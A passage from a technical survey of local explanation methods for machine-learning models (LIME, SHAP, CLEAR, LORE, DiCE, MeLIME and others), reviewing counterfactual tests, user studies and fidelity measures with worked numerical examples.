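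The rule may also underrate some explainers. One question is whether Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts were both from Germany, and the text links Eyharts to France. If the model answers no, "French" should have a positive score for that answer and "German" might have a negative one. The formula adds signed scores, so the two could cancel, and the rule would then predict no change even for a model that compares nationalities perfectly. The label $z=1$ shows that the words mattered but doesn't establish that the model compared them, because a model that checks only one of the two people will also change its answer on some copies.

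Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are not always realistic, since a romance film about smoking is unlikely. They also reordered the paragraphs, which often changed the model's answer, an effect that no score attached to words can predict.

### What crowd workers learned from LIME and SHAP

People might use scores more cleverly than a fixed rule does, or they might misread them. Chen and colleagues recruited 80 crowd workers, 20 for each of three types of explanation and 20 who saw none. Each question gave the height, length and price of a piece of furniture, and workers in the explanation groups also saw an importance score for each measurement. They all had to say whether increasing the length would raise the price. Workers answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback.

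Each question used a different model, trained on its own saddle-shaped function. In about half the cases the function was

$$\text{price} = 30 + (h-h^*)^2 - (l-l^*)^2 ,$$

where $h$ is height, $l$ is length, and $h^*$ and $l^*$ are randomly chosen turning points. The price rises with length up to $l^*$ and then falls. In the other cases the two squared terms had opposite signs.

Chen and colleagues also trained a neural network to answer the same questions from the same information. They propose using such simulated readers as an inexpensive way to choose which explanations to test on people. The ranges for the workers are 95% confidence intervals.

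| Explanation | Crowd workers | Simulated reader, 4 training examples | Simulated reader, 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69.4% ± 12.4 | 92.9% | 99.7% |
| SHAP | 41.4% ± 6.1 | 56.3% | 64.9% |
| Generalised additive model | 45.7% ± 7.2 | 56.0% | 63.5% |
| None | 48.6% ± 5.6 | 52.1% | 60.3% |

(A generalised additive model adds up separate effects of the features, and these effects serve as its explanation.)

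SHAP failed because it answers a different question. Since the price is a sum of a height term and a length term, the Shapley value of length is its own term minus that term's average over the training data. The training lengths are spread evenly over five units on either side of $l^*$, so

$$\phi_{\text{length}} = \frac{25}{3} - (l-l^*)^2 .$$

The value depends only on the distance from the peak. Items one unit below and one unit above the peak both get 7.3, although extra length would raise the price of the first and lower the price of the second. A positive value means that the item's current length gives a higher price than the average over all lengths, but it doesn't imply that a greater length would raise the price further. The impossibility theorems rule out that inference in general.

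An example in the workers' instructions illustrates this. It shows an item priced at \$28, with scores of −8.3 for height and 6.3 for length. These look like SHAP values, because $30 - 8.3 + 6.3 = 28$. For the function above, a length score of 6.3 means that the item is 1.4 units from the peak, but not which side it is on.

A local slope has the right sign, but LIME can estimate one only if its default quartile binning is turned off. With binning on, the length score would be about 8.3 in both bins next to the peak and about −8.3 in both outer bins, so it would be as ambiguous as SHAP's. The simulated reader was almost perfect with LIME, so Chen and colleagues almost certainly ran it without bins. Their result supports local slopes for this question rather than LIME as most people run it.

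The workers' accuracy with SHAP was below 50%, even at the upper end of the confidence interval. This suggests that the scores misled some of them, although the difference from the group without explanations was not statistically significant. Pilot studies had shown how this could happen. The instructions originally said that a positive score means the measurement contributes to a high price. Several participants took this as a strategy for answering, so Chen and colleagues cut the definition from the final version. Accuracy in the LIME group varied widely (standard deviation 28 percentage points) because many workers learned to use the scores but others did not.

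Another experiment in the same paper reversed the ranking. Workers looked at plots of 1,000 explanations and judged whether the model's training data contained a fault, in which the average age had replaced the real ages of some high earners. They were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP and 48.0% with LIME. An explainer's score on a prediction test therefore depends on the question the reader is asked.

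LIME came out far ahead with the simulated reader, as it did with people, but by a larger margin. How quickly the simulated reader learned depended on its design. When Chen and colleagues replaced the reader's neural network with boosted trees, it scored 48% with LIME after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64. A simulated reader can show that an explanation lacks the necessary information, but it can't show whether people will find the information when it is there. Participants in the pilots struggled with three or more features, so the 69.4% score for two features probably overstates how well people would do with an ordinary loan model.

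### Polyjuice and surprising counterfactuals

Writing altered inputs by hand is slow, so *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to write them, using 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Each training example contains the original sentence, a code for the type of change, a copy of the sentence with blanks, and the words that fill the blanks. The eight codes include negation, insertion, deletion and changes of quantity. Given "It is great for kids", the negation code and the copy "It is [blank] great for [blank]", the generator can fill in "not" and "children". Users can choose the code and the blanks or leave both to the generator.

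Unlike the editor in the masking test, which receives a target label, Polyjuice has no information about the task or the model under test, so many of the sentences it generates leave the prediction unchanged. These sentences are useful for testing an explanation, because a reader who understands the model should also know when a change will have no effect.

The generator makes errors even with a filter that removes sentences to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original. Crowd workers rated only 76% to 86% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, as likely to come from a native speaker. The codes make the requested change more likely but don't guarantee it. On test prompts, the negation code raised the success rate for negation from 5% to 47%.

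In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model that detects duplicate questions was 98.2% confident that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" are duplicates. SHAP gave "friend" in the second question a low score, but replacing it with "woman" changed the prediction to "not duplicate". SHAP gave "in depression" a high score, but replacing it with "suicidal" did not change the prediction. As in the "not bad" example, the scores may still be correct about the effect of masking these words.

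To find such cases automatically, Wu and colleagues compare each word's SHAP score $s(t)$ with the average effect of replacing the word. If $G_t$ is the set of generated sentences that change word $t$, $p$ is the model's probability for its original prediction and $e(\hat x)$ is the number of words changed in sentence $\hat x$, the observed effect is

$$D(t) = \frac{1}{|G_t|+1}\Bigl(s(t) + \sum_{\hat x \in G_t} \frac{|p(x)-p(\hat x)|}{e(\hat x)}\Bigr).$$

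The extra $s(t)$ in the average reduces the effect of outliers. Suppose a word has a score of 0.02, and two one-word replacements change the probability by 0.9 and 0.1. Then $D(t) = 1.02/3 = 0.34$, far above the score, so the word matters more than its SHAP score indicates. The method selects the words with the largest gaps in each direction and shows the most extreme sentence for each. As printed, the formula compares a signed score with an absolute change, so a word with a large negative score can look surprising even when the score's magnitude is right.

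Wu and colleagues then tested 13 graduate students who had experience with model explanations. In each round, participants saw a pair of questions, the model's prediction and the SHAP scores. They could write up to ten altered versions and see the model's prediction for each, and they wrote six on average. They then predicted the model's output on six new counterfactuals: two random ones from Polyjuice, two that Polyjuice's selection method had marked as surprising, and two that other graduate students had written to be surprising.

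Participants were wrong on 45% ± 6% of the surprising Polyjuice sentences, the highest error rate of the three groups. Guessing would give 50%. Wu and colleagues plot the other two rates but don't give the numbers. An independent rater judged 95% of the surprising Polyjuice sentences likely to come from a native speaker, compared with 85% of those the students wrote, so the Polyjuice sentences were not simply bizarre. The students took 1.5 to 2 hours to write surprising sentences for just 20 examples.

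The method chose sentences that contradicted the SHAP scores, so the 45% does not estimate how often SHAP misleads people. The random sentences would give a fairer estimate, but isolating the effect of SHAP would also require a group that saw no scores. The study does show that experienced readers can hardly predict the model on some fluent, closely related inputs, even after experimenting with it. The scores may have contributed by directing participants' attention. In 84% of their own versions, participants had changed words with scores in the top 15%, which left them little chance to discover that a low-scoring word mattered.

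### Real neighbours instead of edits

Someone has to check that the altered inputs are realistic, whether a person or a generator writes them. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue for using other records from the same dataset instead. They test the explanations that language models write for their own answers, not LIME or SHAP, but their argument about choosing counterfactuals also applies to those methods.

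They identify three problems with existing counterfactuals. Changing one concept at a time cannot test whether an explanation captures interactions between concepts. Random word insertions and unconstrained edits by a language model can be irrelevant or incoherent, and one earlier method produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast cancer records. And if the altered input is too different, predicting the answer requires knowledge that the explanation could not supply. Suppose a model's explanation for why a hummingbird outweighs a pea is that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. Asking whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mostly tests what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

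Mayne and colleagues therefore converted seven tabular datasets into questions in plain language, such as whether a patient has heart disease. They grouped numerical values into bins and, for most of the datasets, counted two records as neighbours if they differed in at most two features. They also required a mix of true labels among the neighbours. A second language model, acting as the reader, saw the original question, the first model's answer and the neighbour, and predicted the first model's answer for the neighbour. It did so once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

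$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}} .$$

A value of zero means the explanation did not help, and a negative value means it misled the reader. The formula gives about 40% for LIME and −14% for SHAP when applied to the crowd workers' results in the furniture experiment. Ye and colleagues' rule has no equivalent baseline because it cannot make a prediction without an explanation.

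Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain was between 11% and 37% for all 18 models tested, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. But an explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers without reflecting what the model computed. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer, most of the gain remained. For the Qwen 3 models, it fell only from 34.2% to 31.2%. A plausible account of why a patient might have heart disease helps readers predict the answers of many models. A similar control would be useful for LIME and SHAP. Readers would see the scores computed for a different model that made the same prediction, and only the additional accuracy from the right model's scores would count.

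Using real neighbours also has drawbacks. An unusual record may have no neighbour within two features, so the test is biased towards typical cases. When two features differ at once, we cannot tell which one changed the answer. The method also needs a table with many nearly identical records, whereas two film reviews almost never differ in just two words. When Mayne and colleagues extended their test to a non-tabular question-answering dataset, they used a language model to generate the counterfactuals.

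## Local surrogates fitted with samples from across the decision boundary

Altered inputs can also help produce explanations. Samples drawn around the input can miss the decision boundary, as in the step-function example, so several methods include samples from the far side. Their papers all report better results than LIME, but they measure fidelity in different ways, and some of these measures favour the new method.

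### The nearest boundary point

In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest on "half-moons", a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents. For each of three inputs, they drew the line where LIME's surrogate outputs 0.5. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in different directions near the three inputs. Laugel and colleagues argue that LIME samples from the whole dataset, so features that matter everywhere hide features that matter only near the input.

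Their alternative moves the samples to the boundary:

1. Draw samples in a small sphere around the input and run the model on them.
2. If every sample gets the input's predicted class, enlarge the sphere and try again. This search is known as growing spheres.
3. Take the nearest sample with the other class as the boundary point.
4. Draw new samples uniformly in a sphere of fixed radius around the boundary point, and run the model on them.
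5. Fit a linear surrogate to these samples.

Other searches could replace the first three steps. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) takes pairs of points with different predicted classes and uses binary search to find where the class changes between them, then picks the boundary point nearest the input. This takes much less computation than a grid, which needs $R^n$ points for $n$ features with $R$ values each, but it finds only boundary points on the lines between the chosen pairs.

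Laugel and colleagues compared their surrogate with LIME on random forests. They measured local fidelity as the surrogate's AUC at predicting which of the two classes the forest assigns to points in a small sphere around the input. The table gives averages over the test sets.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME, narrower kernel | Boundary-centred surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
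| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit-card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The gain is 0.08 to 0.18 only over the default version of LIME, though the paper reports that range for both versions. On half-moons, narrowing the kernel achieved nearly all of the improvement.

The AUC is undefined when all the points in the test sphere around an input have the same class, so it can only be computed for inputs whose sphere crosses the boundary. For the four real datasets, the sphere's radius was 5% of the distance from the input to the furthest point in the data, so any input with a defined score was very close to the boundary. The surrogate's samples came from a sphere with a radius of 0.3. If the scale is the same, that sphere contained the whole test sphere. For such inputs, it makes little difference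 whether the samples surround the input or the boundary point.

The experiment therefore mainly shows that narrow samples work better than wide ones. Isolating the effect of the centre would also require fitting a surrogate in an equally small sphere around the input. Laugel and colleagues leave for future work the case where the test sphere is too small to reach the boundary. The AUC also depends only on how the surrogate ranks the points, so a surrogate with the right direction scores well even if it puts the boundary in the wrong place.

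### A second experiment on half-moons

In *FIMAP*, Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of data and found that LIME did well. They trained a neural network to output the smallest change that would flip a random forest's prediction for each input. They then reversed the sign of that change and compared its direction with that of LIME's coefficients. The mean cosine similarity across 2,000 inputs was 0.936, where 1 means identical directions.

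Excluding the 10% of inputs that needed the smallest changes raised the similarity to 0.964. The two figures imply an average of about 0.68 for the excluded inputs, which are nearest the boundary. LIME thus agreed least with the flipping directions near the boundary, where the measure used by Laugel and colleagues applies, so the two experiments are compatible.

Part of the disagreement near the boundary may be noise, because the direction of a very short change is hard to estimate. The network learned the flipping directions from a second network that imitated the forest, so they are not known to be correct.

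### CLEAR

CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations viA Regression) searches for the boundary along each feature separately. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, describe the following procedure:

1. Change one feature in regular steps, with all others fixed, until the predicted class flips. Record the flipping value and repeat for every feature.
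2. Draw 50,000 synthetic inputs and run the model on them.
3. Keep about 200 that are close to the input, with a third each from three bands of the model's output: below, around and above the decision threshold.
4. Optionally, add the flipping points from step 1, each with the weight of ten ordinary samples.
5. Fit a regression that has to match the model's output at the input. It may include squares and products of features.
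6. For each feature, solve the regression for the value at which its output reaches the threshold.

The fidelity error is the distance between the true flipping value from step 1 and the predicted one from step 6. The score, percentage fidelity, is the share of flipping values with an error below 0.25, apparently measured in standard deviations of the feature. It excludes features that cannot flip the prediction within the range of the training data.

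Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a 0.30 probability of approval, and the threshold is 0.50. The applicant earns 32 thousand a year and has been employed for three years. The regression has no squared or product terms.

| Feature | True flipping value | Regression slope | Predicted flipping value | Error | Standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 38 | 0.04 | $32 + 0.20/0.04 = 37$ | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
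| Years employed | 9 | 0.02 | $3 + 0.20/0.02 = 13$ | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

Income passes and years employed fails, so the percentage fidelity is 50%.

Adding the flipping point for years employed pulls the slope towards the true value. Suppose that, for this feature alone, the squared distances of the ordinary samples from the input add up to 1,000. The flipping point is six years away, its output is 0.20 higher, and its weight is ten. The new slope is

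$$\frac{0.02 \cdot 1000 + 10 \cdot 6 \cdot 0.20}{1000 + 10 \cdot 6^2} = \frac{32}{1360} \approx 0.0235 ,$$

which moves the predicted flipping value from 13 years to 11.5 and cuts the error from 4 years to 2.5.

The preprint of the same title (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2019) includes a sample report on a similar real case, in which a neural network gave a patient a 0.72 probability of diabetes. Lowering glucose alone flips the prediction at −1.08 on the standardised scale, but the regression puts the flip at −0.72, an error of 0.36. The errors for body mass index and age are 0.17 and 0.18, so the regression passes for two of the three features.

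### What improves CLEAR's fidelity

White and d'Avila Garcez tested CLEAR on neural networks for four datasets and on a support vector machine for Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. They repeated each run of 100 test inputs 20 times. They gave LIME favourable settings, with 15,000 samples, no binning and a choice of kernel widths. "Terms" in the table are the variables in CLEAR's regression, including squares and products.

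| Percentage fidelity | Adult | Iris | Pima diabetes | Credit-card default | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 26% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| CLEAR, up to 8 terms | 35% | 50% | 42% | 27% | 43% |
| CLEAR, up to 14 terms | 80% | 80% | 57% | 39% | 54% |
| CLEAR, up to 14 terms, flipping points added | 80% | 99.8% | 77% | 55% | 81% |

The last row is weak evidence, because the score is computed on the same flipping points that were added to the regression. The improvement shows that a flexible curve can pass near points that get extra weight in the fit. Testing whether the curve also predicts other flips better would require holding some flipping points out of the regression.

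Without the added points, CLEAR's average lead over LIME is 42 percentage points with 14 terms but only 19 with 8 terms, so much of the advantage comes from a more flexible regression. In a comparison of configurations, White and d'Avila Garcez replaced the balanced sample with the synthetic inputs nearest to the explained one, kept everything else the same, and found that fidelity fell. This is the most direct evidence in these papers that sampling from across the decision boundary helps to predict where the model's classification changes.

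The measure is strict because it divides errors in the output by the slope. If a surrogate's output is off by 0.08 at the input and its slope is 0.1 per standard deviation, the predicted flipping value is off by 0.8 standard deviations. An error of 0.08 was typical for LIME on the credit-card data, where its surrogate had an adjusted $R^2$ of about 0.7 and classified over 94% of the test inputs correctly. In one experiment on Adult, CLEAR reached an $R^2$ of 0.97 but a fidelity of only 59%, because White and d'Avila Garcez had not forced the regression through the input.

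Such errors matter when someone uses a surrogate to recommend changes. *Counterfactual Plans under Distributional Ambiguity* (2022) fits LIME surrogates to non-linear classifiers and computes counterfactuals from them. It reports that LIME's imperfect fit to the classifier could make these counterfactuals invalid, meaning that the recommended change would not flip the classifier's prediction.

The comparison may seem unfair because LIME's designers never intended it to predict flipping values. White and d'Avila Garcez reply that a satisfactory explanation has to show how the outcome would have differed with different inputs. They take this requirement from the philosopher James Woodward, and they cite Tim Miller's review of more than 250 papers, which found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. If one accepts this requirement, a surrogate that cannot predict flipping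 values fails as an explanation.

CLEAR's first step already finds the exact flipping values without regression. White and d'Avila Garcez justify adding a regression by arguing that a list of these values doesn't show how features interact. For example, years of employment might matter only for applicants with low salaries. This is a good reason to fit a surrogate, but the surrogate should then also be tested on interactions. CLEAR's score covers only changes to a single feature. Flips that require changing two features at once would be a better test, but the paper mentions them only as data that future versions could add.

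### LORE

LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations) uses a decision tree as its surrogate. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, generate the samples with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly selects, recombines and mutates candidates. For an input $x$ with predicted class $c(x)$, the algorithm looks for samples $z$ with a high value of

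$$\text{fitness}(z) = \mathbf{1}\{c(z) \neq c(x)\} + \bigl(1 - d(x,z)\bigr) - \mathbf{1}\{z = x\} ,$$

where the distance $d$ lies between 0 and 1. The first term rewards a flip, the second rewards closeness, and the third penalises exact copies of the input. With the default settings, LORE works as follows:

1. Start with 500 copies of the input.
2. Keep the candidates with the highest fitness.
3. Let some pairs of candidates swap the values of two features.
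4. Replace some feature values with random draws from that feature's distribution in the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten generations.
6. Run the whole search again, now rewarding samples that keep the input's class, to get 500 more.
7. Fit a decision tree to all 1,000 samples.

The explanation is the path that the input follows through the tree. Counterfactual rules are the paths to the other class that require the fewest changed conditions. In an example from the paper, a tree predicts denial of a loan for a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 because the applicant is at most 25, is a clerk and earns at most 900. The smallest changes that lead to approval are an income above 900 or a different job.

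Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on support vector machines, random forests and neural networks, using the Adult, German credit and COMPAS data (COMPAS concerns defendants' risk of reoffending). The table compares trees fitted to samples from different sources.

| Source of samples | Agreement with the model on the tree's own samples (F1) | Agreement at the input | Counterfactuals that also flip the model |
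|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nearest test inputs | 0.855 | 92.4% | 34.9% |
| Nearest inputs plus random samples | 0.904 | 94.6% | 49.4% |
| The same, balanced by repeating samples | 0.965 | **96.8%** | 49.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | **0.993** | 96.2% | **58.8%** |

(F1 combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1.)

The first column measures how well each tree fits the samples used to build it, so a sampler can score highly by producing samples that are easy to fit. The last column is a better test because it compares the tree with the model on a new input. Repeating samples until the classes were balanced did not improve that score, but adding the genetic algorithm's new samples did. The location of the samples from the other class therefore matters as well as their number.

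Even so, about four in ten of LORE's counterfactuals changed the tree's prediction but not the model's. This may be partly because the fitness function rewards closeness to the input in both runs. Half the samples therefore gather around the input and the other half just beyond the boundary, with few in between if the input is far from the boundary. Suppose the input is at 0 on some feature, the samples with its class reach 2, and the model's prediction changes at 10. The tree can then split anywhere between 2 and 10 and still fit its samples perfectly. LORE builds its counterfactual by moving the input just past the split, which may be well short of the model's boundary.

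LORE's surrogate agreed with the model at the input more often than LIME's in six of nine combinations of dataset and model, with the clearest gains on COMPAS. LIME did better on the neural networks for Adult (99.8% against 91.8%) and German credit, and very slightly better on the support vector machine for Adult. Agreement at the input is weak evidence about local behaviour, since a surrogate that always returned the input's own class would score 100%. Guidotti and colleagues also report higher and less variable F1 scores for LORE, but each method was scored on its own samples. LORE's tree was tested on a compact cluster, which is an easier task than LIME's linear model faced on widely scattered points.

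### A classifier made only of counterfactuals

A surrogate might need very few samples if they are well chosen. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which generated the counterfactuals for the necessity and sufficiency tests. They also tested how much a person could learn about a model from DiCE's counterfactuals, using a simple classifier in place of the person. The classifier stores the original input and up to ten counterfactuals, and gives any new point the class of the nearest stored point.

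For each input, they drew 1,000 test points from each of three spheres, with radii of 0.5, 1 and 2 median absolute deviations (a measure of a feature's typical spread). They then compared the classifier's predictions at these points with those of a small neural network and those of LIME's surrogate, which was fitted to 5,000 samples. They scored both models by F1 for the class on the far side of the boundary.

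With four counterfactuals and the smallest sphere on Adult, the nearest-neighbour classifier scored 0.44 and LIME scored 0.19. The classifier also beat LIME in most other configurations across the four datasets. The exception was the smallest sphere on LendingClub, where the classifier with ten counterfactuals scored lower than LIME because it missed many points on the far side of the decision boundary. Its precision was still higher, at 0.61 against 0.19, because LIME assigned most points to the far side.

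The test is less local than its radius suggests, because the radius limits only the numerical features. The categorical features take any of their values at random. This version of the Adult dataset has two numerical features and six categorical ones, which average 4.5 values each. Fewer than one test point in 2,000 would therefore match the input in all six categories, and a typical point differs in four or more. On this dataset, the test mostly measures how well each method predicts the effect of large changes to a person's job, education and marital status, which is a reasonable thing to measure.

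DiCE's main innovation, a term that rewards variety among the counterfactuals, made little difference. Simpler searches gave similar F1 scores except on LendingClub, although they often could not find ten distinct counterfactuals. Performance rose quickly with the first few counterfactuals, and Mothilal and colleagues suggest that two may be enough on these datasets. If so, most of the benefit comes from having any points across the decision boundary.

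### Locality against coverage

Moving the samples from the input to the boundary can change which feature gets the highest score. In a hypothetical model, the probability of approval rises slowly with savings and jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 when income passes a threshold. For an applicant far below the threshold, a small change in savings changes the output, but a small change in income does not. A surrogate fitted at the threshold gives nearly all the weight to income. That surrogate is useful to an applicant who wants the decision reversed, but it misdescribes how the model responds to small changes in this application.

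An input may also be about equally far from several boundaries. Suppose a model classifies a body temperature as normal between 36 and 38 degrees, and the input is 37. A surrogate fitted at 36 gives temperature a positive slope, and one fitted at 38 gives it a negative slope. Growing spheres stops at whichever boundary a random sample crosses first, so the sign of the score depends on the random seed. CLEAR reduces this problem by searching along every feature, and DiCE by returning several counterfactuals, but a single linear surrogate still averages over the boundaries they find, so the two slopes in the temperature example would cancel.

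Critics disagree about whether LIME's samples are too wide or too narrow. Laugel and colleagues object that the samples reflect the whole dataset. White and d'Avila Garcez object in their preprint, but not in the published version, that LIME's weights are too concentrated around the input. Laugel and colleagues want the surrogate to describe a small sphere at the nearest boundary, while White and d'Avila Garcez want it to describe the whole stretch from the input to just beyond the boundary.

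Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, argue that the region a surrogate is fitted to should depend on the question being asked. A customer who was refused credit may want to know how they differ from similar customers who were accepted, while a regulator may be looking for signs of discrimination. These questions need different information from the model. Three of the five authors also worked on the 2018 paper, whose method they now criticise because one boundary point may not represent the boundary around an input and nothing determines how large the sphere should be.

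This argument resolves much of the dispute over fidelity measures. CLEAR's score suits someone who wants to know what would flip a decision, and LIME's low score does not show that its slopes are wrong for other purposes, so no single fidelity score can rank all these methods. However, a user who knows the question still has to decide which of several boundaries to choose and how far to sample.

The size of the region is especially hard to control when there are many features. Samples drawn uniformly from inside a sphere in 20 dimensions lie almost entirely near its surface, and only about one in a million falls within half the radius of the centre. A surrogate fitted to them therefore describes the model at a distance of roughly one radius from the boundary point. Reducing the radius brings the samples closer but removes information about any part of the boundary further away.

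Better coverage also takes more time. CLEAR took 24 to 48 seconds per input on a desktop computer, while LIME took about 0.1 seconds in the experiment by Chapman-Rounds and colleagues, although on simpler data. CLEAR's first step may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether LIME has missed a nearby boundary. It searches along each feature until the class flips, which shows how far away the boundary is in each direction and whether LIME's samples extend that far. The search doesn't check whether the points it finds are similar to the data, so the nearest flip may be a combination of values that no real applicant would have.

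## Local surrogates fitted with samples from a generative model

A sampler that has learned what real data look like should rarely produce combinations that no real applicant would have. Several extensions of LIME rely on this idea and follow the same recipe:

1. Train a generator on data like the model's own training data, or fit a simpler estimate of their distribution.
2. Use it to draw altered copies of the input.
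3. Run the model on each copy.
4. Describe each copy in features that people can read.
5. Fit the surrogate to these descriptions and the model's outputs.

The fourth step is difficult because a generated face may differ from the original in hair, lighting and expression all at once, and no on/off list describes those changes. LIME avoids this problem by choosing the on/off list first and building the sample from it, so the list always records exactly what changed.

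Numerical columns need no translation, but realistic samples cause another problem for them. Suppose height and weight are perfectly correlated in the generated patients, and the model's output is the standardised weight. Any two slopes that add up to 1 then fit the outputs perfectly. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and is LIME's default, gives each column a slope of about 0.5, although the model's output does not depend on height. If the correlation were 0.9, enough samples would separate the effects of the two columns, but the variance of each slope would be about five times as high as with independent columns. Drawing the columns independently makes the slopes easy to estimate but produces unrealistic patients, such as very tall ones with very low weights.

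In their survey of LIME variants, Knab and colleagues class these methods as changes to sample generation. They put MeLIME among the methods that sample from a neighbourhood, and ALIME (which uses an autoencoder), GMM-LIME (a mixture of normal distributions) and SEGAL (a generative model for time series) among those that sample from an estimated data distribution. They list all four as remedies for unstable explanations, and all but SEGAL also as remedies for poor fidelity.

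Stability and fidelity are different goals. *ABLE* (2025) defines stability as robustness to small changes in the input or to a new random seed. An explainer that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. Realistic samples do not guarantee either stability or fidelity.

### MeLIME

*MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) lets the user choose among four generators. In each, a radius $r$ limits how far the samples can be from the input.

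| Generator | How it makes a sample |
|---|---|
| KDEGen | Picks a random training point within $r$ of the input and adds normal noise |
| KDEPCAGen | Does the same after compressing the columns into a few principal components, then converts the result back |
| VAEGen | Encodes the input as a short list of numbers with a variational autoencoder, shifts each number by up to $r$, and decodes the result |
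| Word2VecGen | Replaces one random word with a word that occurs in similar contexts |

The user also supplies a function that turns each sample into readable features, such as word counts. The surrogate can be a linear model, a small decision tree or a set of summary statistics, for example the mean prediction when a given word changes.

MeLIME draws samples in batches and refits the surrogate to all samples so far after each batch. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the scores before and after the latest batch, and there are $d$ scores, the average change is

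$$\delta = \frac{1}{d}\lVert \alpha_2 - \alpha_1 \rVert_1 .$$

Sampling stops when $\delta$ falls below a chosen threshold and the surrogate's error has also converged. (The printed algorithm has the inequalities the wrong way round and would stop while the scores were still changing.)

The rule can stop sampling while the error is still large, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total and so changes the scores less. For scores that behave like averages, the typical error after $k+1$ batches is $\sqrt{k}$ times the latest change. After 101 batches, a change of 0.01 can therefore accompany an error of 0.1. The rule also doesn't ensure coverage. In the earlier step-function example, with the threshold three standard deviations away, two batches of 100 normal samples would both miss the step 76% of the time. Both surrogates would then fit their samples perfectly with a slope of exactly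 zero, and sampling would stop.

Botari and colleagues compared MeLIME with LIME on a neural network that predicts how far along a spiral a point lies. At the point they explained, (0, 8), the spiral runs almost parallel to the $x_1$ axis, so $x_1$ should get most of the weight. It did with MeLIME, but LIME gave high importance to $x_2$. They attribute this to LIME's sampling points between the arms of the spiral, where the network had no training data. The width of LIME's sampling is another possible cause. If the data include the inner turn of the spiral, the distance along the spiral is about 32 at the input but only about 2 directly below it, at $x_2 \approx 1.6$, so $x_2$ matters over a wide area. A comparison with narrow normal samples, drawn without a generator, would have separated the two causes.

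The second test explained a random forest's prediction for one iris flower. The surrogate's output differed from the forest's by about 0.12 with LIME and by at most 0.04 with MeLIME. This difference measures fidelity directly, but only for one flower. If LIME used its default bins, part of its error came from the binning, and even perfect samples would not remove that part. Both of MeLIME's surrogates ranked petal length and width highest, as Botari and colleagues expected from plots of the flowers. Those plots show which measurements separate the species, but the forest may rely on different ones.

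For images, they explained a classifier's predictions for one handwritten five and compared the resulting maps by eye with those of eight other explainers. Negative scores marked places where extra ink would turn the five into another digit. The autoencoder alone might produce much of this pattern, because its samples are digits that gradually turn into one another. Randomising the classifier's weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would show how much of the map depends on the classifier.

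In the text example, a classifier gave a film review a 0.710 probability of being positive. Replacing "refreshing" with "dull" lowered this to 0.470, and MeLIME gave "refreshing" a high score. Some other samples were odd, such as "Elegant technology for wonderful masses", which raised the probability to 0.820. Botari and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust the classifier. The classifier was a Naive Bayes model, which adds up a contribution from each word, so they could have checked MeLIME's scores against the classifier's weights.

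### Inpainting the regions that LIME removes

For images, LIME's on/off features can stay the same while a generative model fills the patches that are switched off. An inpainting model fills a missing region so that the picture looks natural. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses such fills to search for the region whose replacement most changes a classifier's decision. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) adds an inpainting model called DeepFill to LIME and names the result LIME-G. LIME-G masks the same random sets of patches as LIME but fills them with plausible content instead of grey. The regression does not change, and a zero still means that the original patch was removed.

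They first checked whether inpainting removes an object more completely than simpler fills do. They replaced the bird in 1,000 photographs and ran a classifier on the results. The classifier still predicted the correct class for 26.4% of the images after blurring, 13.3% after greying out and 8.9% after inpainting. Random noise lowered this to 4.4%, but the resulting images don't look like real photographs.

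They then compared LIME and LIME-G on 2,000 images from each of two datasets, ImageNet (mostly objects) and Places365 (scenes). For the stability test, they used 1,000 images from each dataset and ran both methods with five random seeds and 500 samples per run.

| Measure | LIME | LIME-G |
|---|---|---|
| Object localisation error, ImageNet | 28.05% | 26.55% |
| Deletion score, ImageNet (lower is better) | 0.136 | 0.117 |
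| Deletion score, Places365 (lower is better) | 0.192 | 0.158 |
| Rank correlation between seeds, ImageNet, 50 patches | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation between seeds, ImageNet, 150 patches | 0.16 | 0.38 |

The localisation error is the share of images in which a box drawn around the highlight misses the labelled object. The difference is 30 images out of 2,000. Highlights score better on this measure when they agree with people's labels, even though the classifier may rely on the background.

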